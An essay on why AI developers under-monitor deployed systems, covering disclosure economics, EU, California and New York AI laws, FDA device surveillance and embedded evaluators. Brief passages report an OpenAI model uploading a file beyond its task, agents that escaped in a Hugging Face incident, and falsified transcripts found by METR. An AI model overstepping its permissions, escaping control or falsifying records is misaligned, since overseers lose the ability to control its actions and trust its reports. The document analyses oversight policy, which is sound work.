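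The case for letting firms stay silent is stronger when the information concerns danger. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) argue in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that customers benefit from hearing whatever a firm knows, but that a firm will find out more if it is allowed to hide bad news. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could therefore be better overall, even when firms are liable only for negligence. If firms must pay for all the harm their products do, the choice of rule makes no difference. Customers who will be fully compensated have no reason to pay less for a riskier product, so a firm loses nothing by revealing the risk.

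Developers also tend to suspect faults before they measure anything. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that when owners start out knowing more than buyers, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes be better. In the chatbot example, the developer that bears 30% of the harm loses $2 million by testing if the chance of a fault is 20%, but $3.5 million if the chance is 50%. Developers who think a fault is more likely therefore expect to lose more from a test whose results they would have to publish.

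### Why developers look anyway

Developers do monitor their deployed systems, sometimes at their own expense. One reason is to protect their reputation, but this mostly motivates them to look for faults that outsiders can trace. Cameras on Austin's school buses caught Waymo's violations, so Waymo would get bad publicity whether or not it counted them. If a chatbot gives a million people slightly worse advice, hardly anyone will connect a bad decision with the chatbot. The harm may also come to light long after the launch, as it did with several of the incidents involving AI agents, and by then the manager who saved money on the measurement may have another job.

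Lawsuits can discourage companies from monitoring their systems or push them to do it. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI ignored flags on a user's messages. A company that had never scored its users' messages couldn't face that allegation, so a cautious lawyer might wrongly conclude that it is safer not to monitor. But the family also alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, which faults the company for failing to look for problems. If courts take this kind of allegation as seriously as the first, companies can no longer easily defend themselves by saying they didn't know.

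Some customers can measure a system's behaviour themselves, as Stella Laurenzo's team at AMD did with Claude Code. A large customer can also require a measurement in its contract, or move to a competitor if the developer refuses. Someone who asks a free chatbot about a medical problem can neither measure the system's behaviour nor negotiate a contract, so pressure from customers is weakest for some of the most sensitive uses.

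Many employees of these companies also want to know whether their beliefs are true. The OpenAI researchers who studied deployment simulation published corrections that made their method look worse. Employees can also complain, resign or talk to a regulator, and California now protects some of them when they report serious dangers. But to check those beliefs, they need computing time, access to conversations and a manager who will let them spend a month on a question that may have a boring answer.

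### Laws that require looking and laws that require telling

A law can change these incentives by requiring developers to look for faults or to report the faults they find. A law that only requires reporting may further discourage developers from looking.

| Law | Who and from when | Duty to look | Duty to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, under the provider's own plan | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them |
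| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Yes, for large-scale risks | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models, since January 2026 | As far as the developer's own published framework provides | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident happened |

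Article 72 contains the clearest duty to monitor. A provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's life, to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. But the provider writes the monitoring plan. If the law applied to the boiler company, its staff could in good faith have written a plan based on response times and "helpful" clicks, and a regulator would have to know what was missing to ask for more.

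The article covers high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and most chatbots fall outside it. It will also have little effect for some time. The requirements that providers must monitor were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 55 already obliges providers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess very large-scale risks, but it doesn't require them to check whether an assistant has started to guess.

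SB 53 leaves more to developers. A developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, and then follow it, so the tests it has to run depend on what it promised. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, but this duty doesn't by itself require it to make one.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Flattery, misrouted requests and needless resets fall far below that threshold. New York's law, which its legislature revised to resemble California's, has a similar scope.

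Reporting deadlines begin when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents faces no deadline. An OpenAI model uploaded a file to support a citation, and OpenAI discovered this about seven months later. Even if SB 53 had treated the upload as a critical incident, the 15 days for reporting it would have started only when OpenAI discovered it.

The penalties may be too small to change that. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. In the invented example, the developer that bears 30% of the harm saves $2 million by not looking. A single $1 million fine wouldn't persuade it to look, even if it were certain to be caught, but the embarrassment of breaking a safety law might.

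### What happened with medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated medical devices that use AI for much longer. Manufacturers must report serious injuries and malfunctions, but the expectation that they monitor performance is weaker. *From Bench to Bedside*, an article on governing AI in health care, quotes the FDA's 2025 draft guidance as saying that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". Such guidance is only a recommendation, and a draft carries less weight than a final version.

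*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools include a plan for surveillance after release. The figure comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), which examined the approval documents of 692 devices and found that 9.0% of the documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale.

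This claim is slightly different, because a prospective study is more demanding than a plan. Some of the other 91% may have had a plan without a study. The reviewers also counted only what the public documents contained, and a manufacturer could monitor its device without saying so there. Studies described in the documents may also never have been carried out. The figure is good evidence that the public can seldom see any commitment to monitor, but it doesn't show how many manufacturers actually monitor their devices.

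Other counts are similar. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices (78%), and three of those had a registered trial.

Reporting rules alone produce figures that are hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that, of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023, 5.2% had reports of harmful events after release and manufacturers had recalled 5.8%. Both rates are lower than for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer, but the rates could also be low because some harm goes unreported. If a program misses a tumour on a scan, for example, the doctor may miss it too, and no one will file a report.

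Dolin and colleagues would make the duty to look much more specific. A manufacturer would decide in advance how large a fall in performance matters, call it τ, and then test whether

performance at release − performance now > τ

with a known rate of false alarms. It would also check particular groups of patients separately. If a law required this, a manufacturer couldn't look at a disappointing result and decide afterwards that the fall was too small to matter. It would still have to pay doctors to establish the right answers, which the researchers regard as one of the main unsolved problems. Their proposal is for programs that make predictions, such as a diagnosis, and they don't extend it to chatbots.

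### Outsiders inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of its proposals was that AI companies should have embedded third-party evaluators, who do their testing from inside the company. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court.

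Incentive theory gives a reason to expect some benefit from embedded evaluators. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. The engineer with 40 hours would then earn her bonus for the benchmark, while a colleague on a fixed salary would read transcripts all week. An embedded evaluator does that colleague's job but works for someone else, and so has less to lose if the launch is late.

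Access is the other advantage. Vadlamani and colleagues say that outside researchers and users can usually only question a system and study its answers. Trusted auditors may see some of the company's documents and test methods, and its own teams can see everything. An evaluator working alongside those teams could have the failure rate in long conversations computed from real traffic, which no outsider can do today.

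But evaluators can also adopt the company's beliefs, much as a careful briefing would have kept the shopkeeper's consultant from discovering the mistake about prices. And if the company can choose, pay and replace them, they have a reason not to be too troublesome.

The best evidence on that last point comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors themselves, paid them from a common fund and had some of the readings checked. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.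 The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. The auditors also had an easier job than an AI evaluator, because the law already specified what to measure.

Little direct evidence from AI companies exists so far because the pledges are so recent. The closest is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR found falsified transcripts, which suggests that outsiders can add something even when a company has examined its own records. But OpenAI invited METR in when everyone already knew that the agents had escaped, so the investigation provides little evidence of whether evaluators would have noticed in May.

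It would be a better test if the evaluators chose quantities the company has never computed, asked the staff to write down what they expect, and published their predictions alongside the measured values. If the staff were nearly always right, the company could reasonably spend less on checking. If they were often wrong, the evaluators would have found outdated assumptions that the company's own monitoring had missed.
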